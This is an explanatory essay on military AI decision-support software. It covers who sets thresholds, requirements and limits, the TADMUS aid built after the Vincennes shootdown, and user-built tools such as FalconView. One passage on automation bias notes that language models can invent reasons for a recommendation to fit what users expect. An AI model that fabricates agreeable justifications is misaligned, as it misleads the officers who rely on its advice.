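# Who decides what AI decision-support tools military staffs get, and how much judgement is left to them

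## What decision-support software does for a military staff, and who decides about it

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or analyses information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. Such systems date from the 1970s. Early ones ran on decision trees that programmers built by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have since moved towards training the systems on data. Armed forces use them in command and control, in which a commander and staff understand a situation, decide what to do, and direct forces. The staff are the officers and soldiers who prepare the commander's decisions and turn them into orders.

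*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on a panel in The Hague where Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can use force on the basis of its own output, while a decision-support system needs a person to turn its output into action. How much that person can decide depends on earlier choices about the software, which someone else has usually made.

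### Where software enters a staff's work

A brigade, division or corps headquarters splits its staff into sections such as intelligence, current operations, plans, logistics and communications. When a mission arrives, the planners work out what it demands and draw up several candidate plans, called courses of action. They test each one against the enemy's likely moves and take a recommendation to the commander, who accepts, changes or rejects it. Then they write the orders. Meanwhile, another part of the headquarters follows the current fight, tracking where its own units are, what the sensors have picked up and which targets deserve artillery or aircraft.

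Software is now used in nearly all of this work. To sort incoming data, image-recognition models pick out tanks, aircraft and buildings in satellite and drone footage, and language models search intercepted messages and social media. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the US firm Palantir that combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and ships' tracking signals. Palantir says users can write their own rules for when it alerts them and ask it questions in plain English. At later stages, software plots friendly and enemy units on a shared map, flags possible targets, matches weapons to them, plans resupply, and drafts and criticises courses of action.

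*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveys the tasks that mostly American developers and officials advertise for these tools. It sorts them into three categories: situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Prediction includes forecasting uprisings and estimating a plan's chance of success. Some of the tools exist, while others are only proposals, and the larger products cover all three categories.

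The heading a tool falls under affects how easily people can catch its mistakes, as Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence firm Thales, said on the panel that Woodcock reported. If a model mislabels an object in a satellite image, several people handle the label before anyone acts on it, and one of them may notice the error. If a model proposes the action itself, a mistake goes through far less human checking before it has an effect.

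### What the tools do well and badly

Decision-support tools do best on narrow tasks where the outcome depends largely on physics. Probasco and colleagues give the example of predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which relies on well-understood laws and directly applicable data. They also list small tools with an obvious purpose, such as one that finds a sniper's blind spots from an image and one that checks documents before their release to allies. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, a much larger product, for the similarly bounded task of supporting the steps of firing artillery.

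Decision-support tools run into problems when their scope is unclear or the setting changes. A model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Forecasts of shopping, traffic and supply chains went wrong in 2020 because the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators don't always notice when performance declines. Chat-style assistants add another problem, because an interface that seems able to do anything encourages operators to use it for things that nobody has tested. The CSET paper describes early demonstrations of a military assistant that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, write courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle through conversation.

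Scope also covers who uses the tool. A tool that summarises reports may work well for a trained intelligence officer but poorly for a senior commander, who lacks the background to spot what the summary left out or made up.

The data can also be unreliable or scarce. Units with bad radio links report their positions late or wrongly, and one busy sensor can send so much data that both people and software give too much weight to the area it covers. The enemy also hides and deceives. Some questions have few past cases to learn from. For example, there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings on which to train a forecasting model. Developers can fill gaps with simulated data where they understand the mechanics and can test them, as with missiles and ships, but this works much less well for political or social behaviour.

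Some uncertainty remains however much data a staff collects. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. After enough tosses, an observer can be nearly sure that heads comes up half the time, but still cannot predict the next toss. Predicting an enemy's next move involves much of the same uncertainty, because the enemy is also making choices and may choose so as to defeat the forecast. Few tactical or operational military models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. Staffs still use such models, with some reason, because they help staffs structure decisions and challenge a commander's assumptions.

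Users also have weaknesses, such as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Experimenters have measured this bias in several settings. Language models can make it worse by inventing reasons for a recommendation that fit what the user expected to hear.

The CSET analysis describes how these tools fail but does not measure how often. It is based on public descriptions and, by its own account, lacks exact information about the products' inner workings. It dates from April 2025, and its warning about language models is qualified with "for now". Better models may make fewer factual errors, but they will not provide combat data that nobody has collected or knowledge of what an opponent has yet to decide.

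### Seven points at which somebody decides about a tool

Decision-support software for a military staff involves at least seven decisions, made by different people, though people outside the field tend to picture only one, whether to buy it. The table shows who usually makes each decision in the US forces. Where possible, it follows the Software Acquisition Pathway, a procedure for buying custom software set out in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), also known as DoD Instruction 5000.87.

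| Decision | What it settles | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Which part of the staff's work gets software | The sponsor, an official with authority to state the users' need; often a senior headquarters |
| Writing the requirement | What the system must do | The operational community drafts it; the sponsor approves it |
| Building | Design, training data, default settings, what the screen shows | A program manager and the contractor's developers |
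| Testing | Whether it works, for whom and in what conditions | The program's testers and independent test organisations |
| Fielding | Which units get it, and when | Whoever the program's user agreement names; service leaders and Congress for lasting money |
| Setting and switching off | Thresholds, areas, alerts, on or off | The unit's commander and operators, as far as the design lets them |
| Limiting its uses | Tasks for which nobody may use it | Commanders by order, the department by policy, the supplier by contract |

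In military procurement, a requirement is the official statement of what a system must do, and the defence department buys and tests the system against it. An operational test is a trial with ordinary military users under field-like conditions before the system is widely distributed. A program of record is a system with its own approved place and continuing funding in the US defence budget. A tool without that status can disappear when a commander moves on, even if it is popular with units. An integrator is the firm or office that combines parts from several developers and fits the result into a military organisation.

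The end user, or operator, is the person who works with the tool in an operation, as distinct from the office that buys it. Operators have the most control over the decision in the sixth row. They mostly take part in the decisions above it because someone has asked them to. The standard way to involve them is user-centred design, in which developers start by studying the users' work and then test each version with them. This gives the developers better information but does not by itself give operators a vote.

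The building stage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because programmers end up settling questions that nobody else has answered, for example when they have to put a number in a settings file. On Woodcock's panel, Klonowska listed several such questions: what level of accuracy is enough, whether a false positive counts in the same way as collateral damage, and whether the comparison is with a human soldier or something else. She said that if the military and its lawyers leave these open, the designers will have to deal with them.

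CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* advises governments to involve senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. Those decision-makers may want different things from the analysts and planners who operate the systems. Probasco and colleagues concentrate on the last two rows of the table. They want the commander to set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a tool, keep every deployment reversible, and end it when conditions change in ways that would make the software perform worse. They cite as a precedent the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire on its own. Crews enable that mode only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol.

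### Control over the decision and control over the tool

Control over a decision means being able to accept, change or reject what the tool proposes in a given case. This differs from control over the tool, which means deciding what developers build, how the tool is set, when units get it and when it is switched off. The public argument about military AI has mostly concerned control over the decision, under headings such as "a human in the loop". In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) objects that a person at the end of a process may give only the appearance of control, and that focusing on this last stage draws attention away from earlier ones such as data preparation. She points to life-cycle models of control, which include the people who develop, test, evaluate and retire a system as well as those who use it.

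An invented example shows how much the two kinds of control can differ. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. Software scores each vehicle on how much it resembles a launcher and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, it detects 90% of the launchers and falsely flags 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles. With a high threshold, it detects 70% and falsely flags 0.1%.

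| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 99 | about 10 |
| Alerts for the staff to check | 189 | about 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 88% |
| Launchers never flagged | 10 | 30 |

At the low threshold, more than half of the alerts are wrong even though the false alarm rate is only 1%, because other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to one. In both columns, the staff officer who checks the alerts has full control over the decision, since she can reject any of them. But she has to be suspicious all day with the low threshold, while the high one has her confirming alerts that are nearly always right, which is the kind of work in which people stop looking. The high threshold also misses 30 launchers, which she cannot find by checking the alerts more carefully.

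Lowering the threshold finds 20 more launchers but produces about 89 more false alerts, or roughly 4.5 for each extra launcher. If all misses count the same and all false alerts count the same, the low threshold is better only when missing a launcher is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alert. That is clearly so if a false alert just takes up five minutes of an analyst's time, but it may not be if some false alerts get past a tired analyst and lead to a strike on a farmer's lorry. Weighing these harms is a military and moral judgement, and whoever sets the threshold makes it, perhaps without noticing, before the officer uses the software.

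The right threshold can also change. If the same software, with the same low threshold, is moved to a region where only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, it will flag 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only about one alert in twelve will be right. A staff that can change the threshold will adapt within the hour, but one that has to ask the contractor for a new release will wait or start to ignore the alerts.

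### Does cheaper prediction make human judgement worth more?

The example separates a prediction (this vehicle is probably a launcher) from a judgement (how bad a miss is, compared with a false alert). An influential argument about AI and war rests on this distinction. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that AI is no simple substitute for human decision-making. Machine learning lowers the cost of statistical prediction, which makes the good data and clear judgement that go with it more valuable, much as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. According to a summary from Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, the argument treats a decision as a combination of data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about how best to act in line with goals and values, and an action.

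The reasoning comes from an economic model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017). In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff in every state of the world, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state. Prediction is estimating which state is likely, and judgement is working out the risky action's payoff in each state, which takes effort. In the launcher case, striking is the risky action and holding fire is the safe one. A more accurate prediction that the vehicle is a launcher is of little use to a commander who has not worked out what a strike would be worth if the prediction is right and how much harm it would do if the prediction is wrong.

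Commercial firms that do well with machine learning tend to have plentiful data and a fairly clear idea of what they want, but armies at war often have neither. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect that forces which adopt AI will become more complex organisations, because they will need more people to manage data and make judgements, and that opponents will target both. They foresee uncertainty, organisational friction and chronic controversy rather than quick robotic wars.

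The main objection is that prediction and judgement cannot be separated so neatly. Bode criticises dividing tasks according to what humans and machines each do better, because this assumes that their strengths are fixed and overlooks the new weaknesses that combining them creates, such as people's poor vigilance when they supervise a machine. She prefers the term "distributed agency", meaning a capacity to decide and act that arises from the interaction between people and machines and cannot be divided between them afterwards. Klonowska made a similar point in The Hague, saying that it becomes impossible to tell the machine's influence on a decision from the human's. If they are right, any scheme that separates prediction from judgement would be a poor fit for human-machine teaming, in which people and software divide a task and each affects what the other does.

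The objection is right that the officer at the screen will see her sense of what a launcher looks like, and of how suspicious to be, drift with the alerts she receives. It does less damage to the economic claim about what is scarce and valuable, which can hold even if the boundaries of judgement are somewhat unclear. But the argument does not establish who will do the judging. Judgement could become more valuable whether the staff exercise more of it or a contractor's engineer exercises it once, for everybody, by choosing a threshold.

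### What the formal rules give users

The Software Acquisition Pathway gives users a larger role than most procurement rules do. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction requires active collaboration with end users throughout development and a design process centred on them. Before development proper begins, the sponsor and the program manager must draw up a user agreement, which commits operational users' time to the program and assigns authority to decide which capabilities come first, which features to trade away, whether users accept a release, and whether it is ready for operations. A first usable version must reach an operational environment within a year of the first spending on it, and new releases must follow at least yearly.

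After software is fielded, its sponsor and user community assess its value at least once a year, from the end user's point of view. *Software Acquisition*, a guidance page from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Defense Department's buyers, defines a value assessment as an "outcome-based assessment of mission improvements and efficiencies" together with a finding on whether the outcomes were worth the money. The managers use it to revise plans and funding.

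This gives operators real influence over the tool, but that influence has limits. The sponsor and the program manager write the user agreement, so they decide how much authority the operators get. A bad value assessment informs the next funding decision but does not oblige anyone to withdraw the software. A yearly cycle is also too slow when a threshold needs changing the same day. The pathway is meant for custom software developed for the department, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a commercial product that a headquarters subscribes to.

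The instruction is still in force. *DoW Issuances*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), listed it in September 2026 with its 2020 date and no numbered change. It has become more important since 2020. *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports that a 2025 memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred one for all software development in business and weapon programs. A newer order, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. It calls for use of the pathway and includes continuous feedback among its seven tenets, according to Vance's *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software* (2026).

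For two decades, large US programs had to take their requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a slow review under the Joint Staff. Hegseth ordered an end to it in August 2025, and a Joint Forces Requirement Process has replaced it, according to the 15 January 2026 entry in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The change probably has only a modest effect on decision aids, because the 2020 instruction had already exempted programs on the software pathway from JCIDS. It matters more for tools that arrive as part of a larger weapon or communications program.

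Britain has taken a different approach in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. The publication covers AI across defence, including decision aids. It makes organisations and named senior officers responsible for showing that a system is safe, lawful and consistent with the ministry's ethical principles. How much say an operator gets will depend largely on how each project team meets these requirements.

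DoD Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military AI, barely applies to staff software. The January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive governs weapons, not decision aids as such, so a program that ranks targets for an officer to choose from does not need that review merely because its ranking determines which ones she looks at first.

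## The US Navy's decision aid after the Vincennes shootdown

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Its captain believed the aircraft was a threat to his ship. The incident helped prompt a US Navy research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which built a decision aid for officers who must decide whether to fire in such situations. Some later Navy papers misdate the shootdown to 1986, including *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), the main account of the aid's evaluation.

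TADMUS is a useful test of what user-centred design can achieve. Its researchers studied how naval officers reason, designed displays to suit that reasoning, asked experienced commanders to criticise them, and measured the results in a simulator. Officers liked the aid and did better with it on several measures in the main trial, but eleven years after the shootdown researchers were still running it in a laboratory.

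### An altitude reading without a history

The crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to make their decision in the ship's combat information center, where officers collect sensor reports and direct the weapons. Five people there, each watching a separate display, reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, put part of the blame on the displays, which kept no visible record of earlier altitudes. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, an officer had to remember the last reading and compare it with the current one. In their example, a contact (an aircraft or ship detected by sensors) was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is at 10,000 feet now, so it is diving quickly. An officer who switches between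 three or four contacts a minute has to remember such figures for all of them, and stress weakens short-term memory.

Forgetting a number is a better explanation for one person's mistake than for five people making the same one. The Navy's investigation, the Fogarty report, suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "an unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. People may have seen a dive in the figures because they already expected an attack. A display that draws the aircraft's path would make that mistake harder to make, but it wouldn't remove the expectation.

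An earlier attack on another US warship, USS Stark, also prompted the program. The Stark's commander had judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and the aircraft attacked, killing members of his crew. An aid that only made officers quicker to shoot would have helped the Stark but not the airliner.

The Office of Naval Research paid for TADMUS, which covered training as well as displays. A Navy laboratory in San Diego developed the aid with the contractor Pacific Science & Engineering and the Naval Postgraduate School. They designed it for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who together make the ship's combat decisions.

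### How officers did with the existing displays

The researchers first measured how experienced officers coped with the equipment they already had. Their simulator used six networked computers as the consoles of a cruiser like the Vincennes. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf amid heavy civilian traffic. In each, at least one aircraft of uncertain origin approached and might not answer warnings. It usually flew away, as many do in real incidents. Because no outcome was right or wrong, the researchers had to judge how each team reached its decisions.

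Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, reported preliminary results from ten pilot sessions. Observers recorded 148 errors. In 33 of these, the largest group, a team lost the tactical picture, and in another 21 nobody acted on a message within the team. These counts come from an experiment still in development. Teams seemed to improve from one scenario to the next as they learned the consoles, and the supporting crews varied so much that the researchers decided to replace them with role players.

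Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly report the later baseline test, which used six pairs of active-duty officers, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest plus background traffic. The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it might cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. They recorded an average of 14 such errors, with a range from 9 to 22. On average, the officers took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required.

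Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to prepare a defence once it had come within firing range. Officers also confused track numbers, which identify contacts, mistaking 7003 for 7033. They forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, or held on to a first impression after new information contradicted it. In two cases they fired on a fighter without completing the required steps.

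Hutchins and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the limits of memory and attention. The pattern fits that explanation, but the test did not compare displays, so it could not show how much a better one would help. The researchers also made the scenarios deliberately stressful, so the 50% figure applies to experienced officers under a heavy load and is not an estimate of how they perform on an ordinary watch.

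### From the officers' reasoning to a set of displays

Older decision aids often followed classical decision theory, in which a person lists the options, decides which features matter and how much weight to give each, scores every option and picks the one with the highest total. Few people can do this in three minutes with incomplete data. The TADMUS designers instead took two models from research on how experts decide in their normal work.

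One was the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making, in which an experienced person recognises a situation as similar to an earlier one. She then recalls what to aim for, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what worked last time. In a simple case, she acts on this at once. In a harder case, she imagines carrying out the action, looks for problems, and either changes it or moves on to the next most typical response. She considers responses one at a time instead of comparing several plans.

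The other model, explanation-based reasoning, came from Pennington and Hastie's research on jurors. It applies when there are many facts or the facts seem to conflict. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards the ship and ignores the radio. The pilot may be attacking, trying to harass the ship, or flying without equipment that can receive the warning. The officer builds a story that links the facts, then looks for an action that fits it. She is more confident in a story that accounts for the evidence, is coherent and has no equally good alternative.

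Kaempf, Wolf and Miller had analysed 14 real incidents aboard cruisers to find out how often officers used each kind of reasoning. They identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were assessments of what was going on and 80 were choices of action. Officers reached about 87% of the assessments by matching features to a familiar pattern and most of the rest by building a story. They chose about 95% of their actions by recognition. Only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to settle the incident. The others gathered information, managed resources or put the ship in a better position.

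This evidence gave the designers a reason to concentrate on helping officers understand the situation rather than ranking courses of action. It does not show that decisions based on recognition are right. An officer who matches the situation to the wrong pattern will quickly make the wrong decision, which is one plausible reading of what happened aboard the Vincennes. An aid that copies expert reasoning therefore has to guard against the mistakes experts make.

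The designers gave each reasoning task its own part of the screen, which they called a module. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six of them. Three show most clearly how the team moved from an error to a design:

- **Track history**, later renamed track profile, plotted a contact's altitude against its distance from the ship, along with the path it had flown. It also drew the areas that the contact's weapons and the ship's own weapons could reach. An officer could see a climb or a dive without remembering any numbers.
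- **The response manager** dealt with forgotten actions. It showed each planned step, such as a warning, as a bar on a distance scale, with the earliest and latest points at which the step would work. A marker moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours showed which steps the crew had taken.
- **Basis for assessment** was meant to stop officers from clinging to a first impression. It listed the evidence for and against treating a contact as a threat, and the assumptions that each conclusion needed. If calling an aircraft a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, for example, the officer might send a friendly aircraft to look.

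Advisers with long command experience reviewed the work throughout. Rummel collected users' opinions on earlier versions in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (1995). Hutchins and colleagues report that users wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire, and the designers made it available for every contact.

In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski expected the aid to filter out background traffic and display only potential contacts of interest. By 1996 Morrison and colleagues had adopted the principle that the aid should not filter or extensively process data, and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. But it still labelled contacts as threats or non-threats and ranked them by priority, so its designers had some influence over where a busy officer looked first. After using it, officers asked to be able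 to override both the labels and the ranking.

### The simulator trial of 1996

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team handled two scenarios with the aid and two without it, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. At set times they asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement.

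| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early and middle of scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified, late in scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings, and aiming fire-control radar at a contact | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |
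| Share of talk devoted to critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |

"Significantly" here means that a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the aid made no difference. The early advantage is probably the most valuable result, because an officer who spots a dangerous contact sooner has more ways to respond. By the end of the scenarios, the critical contacts may have become obvious to everyone. The drop in routine talk also fits the design's purpose, since officers could read figures they would otherwise have had to ask for.

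Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the aid 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They complained that it was separate from the map and that its list of priority contacts was too short. They also disliked a module that compared a contact with typical threats, and the designers dropped it. That module had included the readout of electronic signals, one of the subjects on which teams using the aid needed less clarification, so the officers may have benefited from a display they disliked.

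The measured gains apply more directly to the Stark's problem, defending too late, than to the Vincennes's, shooting at a harmless aircraft. Teams using the aid defended themselves sooner against aircraft that experts considered dangerous. The evidence that it would prevent attacks on harmless aircraft was officers' own favourable ratings of the "basis for assessment" display, which is meant to make them question their first impression. The trial did not report fewer mistaken engagements, the kind of error US Patriot missile crews made in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. Officers mostly used the quick-look modules in the upper half of the screen and found basis for assessment most helpful when they had time, so a crew with under four minutes may not get to it.

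The experiment could not separate the effects of individual modules, and the organisations that built the aid also ran the test. The paper's abstract says the aid also increased confidence and reduced workload, but the results section gives no measurement of either. The fairest conclusion is that the aid as a whole helped a few experts notice and respond to threats in a simulator.

### What users disliked in 1998

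The designers used the officers' suggestions to produce a second version, DSS-2, which added a built-in map and a row of buttons for the most urgent contacts. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested DSS-2 with 12 officers. Six had served on ships with Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system. Without prior training on DSS-2, the officers carried out 23 short tasks with a mouse and two monitors, and rated how easy and satisfying the system was to use.

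The officers completed 84% of the tasks, short of the study's goal of 90%. Half failed to identify which contacts were potential threats, and a quarter could not tell whether an aircraft was close enough to fire its weapons. The system also missed its target for ease of use but met its target for satisfaction. All 12 officers said they enjoyed working with it and thought it would be a significant step forward.

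To read an alert, officers had to hold down a small button with the mouse, which many thought unsuitable aboard a ship. They also complained that the numbers beside the alerts had no labels. Some wanted red for threats, as in the Navy's usual symbols. Seven thought the zoom buttons were the wrong way round, and most were surprised that some contacts had no button in the urgent row. Many could not tell whether the response manager was showing recommendations or orders, a serious confusion in a tool meant to leave decisions with the officer.

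Track profile, the display that most directly addressed the Vincennes error, was the only module to miss the targets for both ease and satisfaction in the final questionnaire. Most of the officers first mistook it for a list of the ship's weapons. The expert teams of 1996 had rated the same idea highly, but they had received training and practice, which users need even when a display suits how an expert thinks.

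Twelve people are enough to find common faults but too few to measure how common they are. According to Schmorrow, if a fault affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will run into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 12 participants, that chance is 97% for a fault that affects a quarter of users, but only 46% for one that affects a twentieth. Six of the 12 officers failed to identify the threats, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. One participant also objected that every contact in the Gulf is a potential threat, so the wording of the task may have caused some of the failures.

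### Was good design enough to get the aid aboard a ship?

In September 1998 Schmorrow described the aid as still in development, with a formal test aboard a Navy ship planned for 1999. In June 1999 *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described the program's last experiment, which was still being run in a simulator at a Navy school. It was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the aid and special training with eight that had neither. Four teams had finished, and there were no results yet. It remains unclear whether the ship test went ahead, which parts of the design reached the fleet, and who chose them.

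TADMUS therefore cannot show that the Navy turned down a good tool, but it is evidence against the claim that good user-centred design is enough to get a tool fielded. By 1996 the aid was based on a study of real decisions, officers had critiqued it in several rounds, and it had done well in a controlled trial. Three years later, researchers were still studying it in laboratory experiments.

DSS-2 had missed two of its three usability targets, so a defender of the claim could fairly reply that the design was not yet good enough. But many of the faults were in labels, colours and buttons, which a design team can change by itself. Connecting the aid to a ship was a different kind of job. In the laboratory, the aid received its data directly from the program that generated the scenarios, but at sea it would depend on the ship's own sensors and computers. In 1996, Morrison and colleagues still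 listed better integration with shipboard systems as further work. In the 1999 experiment, the aid ran alongside the simulator with no software link between them, and role players covered for small differences between what the two displayed.

The officers who reviewed the displays could not get the aid integrated by giving more feedback. Integration takes money, engineering work and access to the combat system, and the people who control those things must agree to provide them. The program also aimed only to demonstrate display concepts, not to equip the fleet, and by 1999 its researchers planned to turn their findings into principles and guidelines. Officers had real influence over what the modules looked like and which ones were kept, but their feedback did not oblige anyone to install the aid on a ship.

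## Software written by its own users, from FalconView to the 82nd Airborne's AI tools

Officers reviewed the Navy's decision aid, but some military users have made the software themselves. In the 1990s a few US pilots and university engineers created FalconView, a mapping program that spread through the armed forces while its official replacement ran years late. Since 2025 soldiers have been building AI tools on platforms the Army already runs. This takes much less skill and money than creating FalconView did, but it also lets the Army switch the tools off.

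### Building instead of explaining

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, developed a theory of when users make things for themselves. Jon Lindsay, who later co-wrote the argument about prediction and judgement, applied it to the US military as a doctoral student in *War Upon the Map* (Lindsay 2006). The paper starts from von Hippel's claim that an innovation usually comes from whoever expects to gain most by making it. A user gains as soon as the product works, even if it lacks the market a manufacturer would need.

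A user who buys from a manufacturer has to pay for the product, but she also has to explain what she needs, wait for it, and check that the manufacturer is making the right thing. Economists call these extra burdens transaction costs. They are especially high when she knows how to do a job but can't easily put that knowledge into words. A pilot may see at once that a planning screen is awkward, yet be unable to write a specification for a good one. If explaining becomes harder or building becomes easier, more users will build their own tools.

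Von Hippel expects "lead users" to innovate first, because they meet a need before most others do and will benefit immediately from solving it. They tend to give their work away, partly because other users may improve it and partly for the reputation. Manufacturers usually take over once the need is well understood, though they can also supply toolkits that let users adapt a product themselves.

Studies of industries ranging from scientific instruments to extreme sports equipment support the theory, but the users in those studies were private citizens or company employees. Software gives soldiers a similar opportunity because a program, unlike a tank, can be written in their spare time on an office computer and copied for almost nothing.

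### What the military adds to the cost

Lindsay found several reasons why this is harder in a military. A chain of command can order people to use one tool and forbid another. Software on military computers is supposed to pass certification, a check that it won't weaken security or disrupt other systems. Classified data makes managers more cautious. A manager who allows an uncertified program is blamed if it leaks or corrupts data, but certification shifts that risk to the agency that grants it. The benefits of experimenting are spread over many users, so they rarely outweigh the risk to the manager.

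Military personnel also change jobs every couple of years, and the author of a program often leaves before anyone else understands it. In war, the only expert may be killed. Builders tend to put off writing manuals because it is less enjoyable than writing software. Neither task does much for their careers, since a pilot's promotion depends on flying and superiors may regard programming as a distraction.

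The career problem persists. An alumnus of the Army's AI Scholars program, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute ahead of a January 2026 promotion board, warned that the program conflicted with the promotion system and that the Army would lose technical talent as a result.

Formal procurement has its own weaknesses. Staff officers far from the daily work write the requirements, and contractors may become better at handling the bureaucracy than at serving users. The table rearranges Lindsay's comparison of the two approaches.

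| | Users develop the tool | A formal program buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | First-hand, including what nobody has written down | Second-hand, through written requirements |
| Cost and speed | Cheap, with small gains at once | Slow, with heavy bargaining and coordination costs |
| Capacity | Whatever the builders' spare time and short postings allow | Money, engineers and staff for large projects |
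| Upkeep | Weak documentation, training and maintenance | Support over the system's whole life |
| Official standing | Little; managers may forbid it | Secure |
| Main danger | Harm to other people's data and systems | A costly product that doesn't suit its users |

Slow procurement also drives users to write their own software, and the risks of that software give officials a reason to tighten control.

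### How pilots got FalconView

In the 1980s, planning a combat flight took hours with paper charts, scissors and grease pencils. In 1981 two A-10 pilots who were keen on electronics, Jake Thorn and Jerry Fleming, began writing software on a home computer. A visiting general asked whether the machine could plan a flight. Thorn said yes, although it couldn't yet, and the pair wrote a planner in time for a demonstration a month later. Their next program, FPLAN, travelled between air bases on floppy disks. Officers' wives typed in updates to its navigation data.

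The official planning computer was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. A squadron with about two dozen jets had one at most. Pilots could avoid it for much of their work, but they needed it to load the data cartridges that newer F-16s carried. Two majors in the Air National Guard, a reserve force low on the list for new equipment, built a device that loaded the cartridges from an ordinary PC. Their first prototype was made of wood. Tactical Air Command, which ran the Air Force's fighter squadrons, considered the device unsafe and a threat to its own system, but squadron commanders used it anyway.

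One of the two majors, Robert Sandford, joined the Guard's headquarters staff and in 1992 decided to put a complete planning system on a laptop. He found some unspent money at the end of the budget year. Most of the engineers he approached thought PCs were too weak to display maps, but John Pyles at the Georgia Tech Research Institute took the job. To avoid the delay of a new contract, the Guard used an existing Army contract for simulation software and added the word "simulation" to the project's title. The first version cost $475,000 and reached F-16 crews in June 1994, according to Lindsay. *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView™*, a history by Georgia Tech engineer Bailey, dates the first fielding to 1993.

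FalconView displayed maps and satellite images with transparent layers showing things like a planned route or the range of enemy missiles. Users could save each layer as a small file and share it. Georgia Tech's engineers wrote the code, so Lindsay doesn't count FalconView as a pure user innovation. But Sandford set the priorities and sometimes programmed a prototype to show what he meant. He still flew regularly, which kept his knowledge of the work current. He also turned away requests from crews of other aircraft until the F-16 version worked well.

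This gave the pilots control over the tool. The Air Force's official planning program, AFMSS, demanded that FalconView not let users alter a route on the map or draw in threats. The next versions allowed both. The FalconView team could ignore the protests because its money came from the Guard and the Air Force Reserve.

By 1997 FalconView had an estimated 13,000 users. After a meeting of Air Force generals that year, the AFMSS director lost his job and the program had to adopt the software suite that included FalconView.

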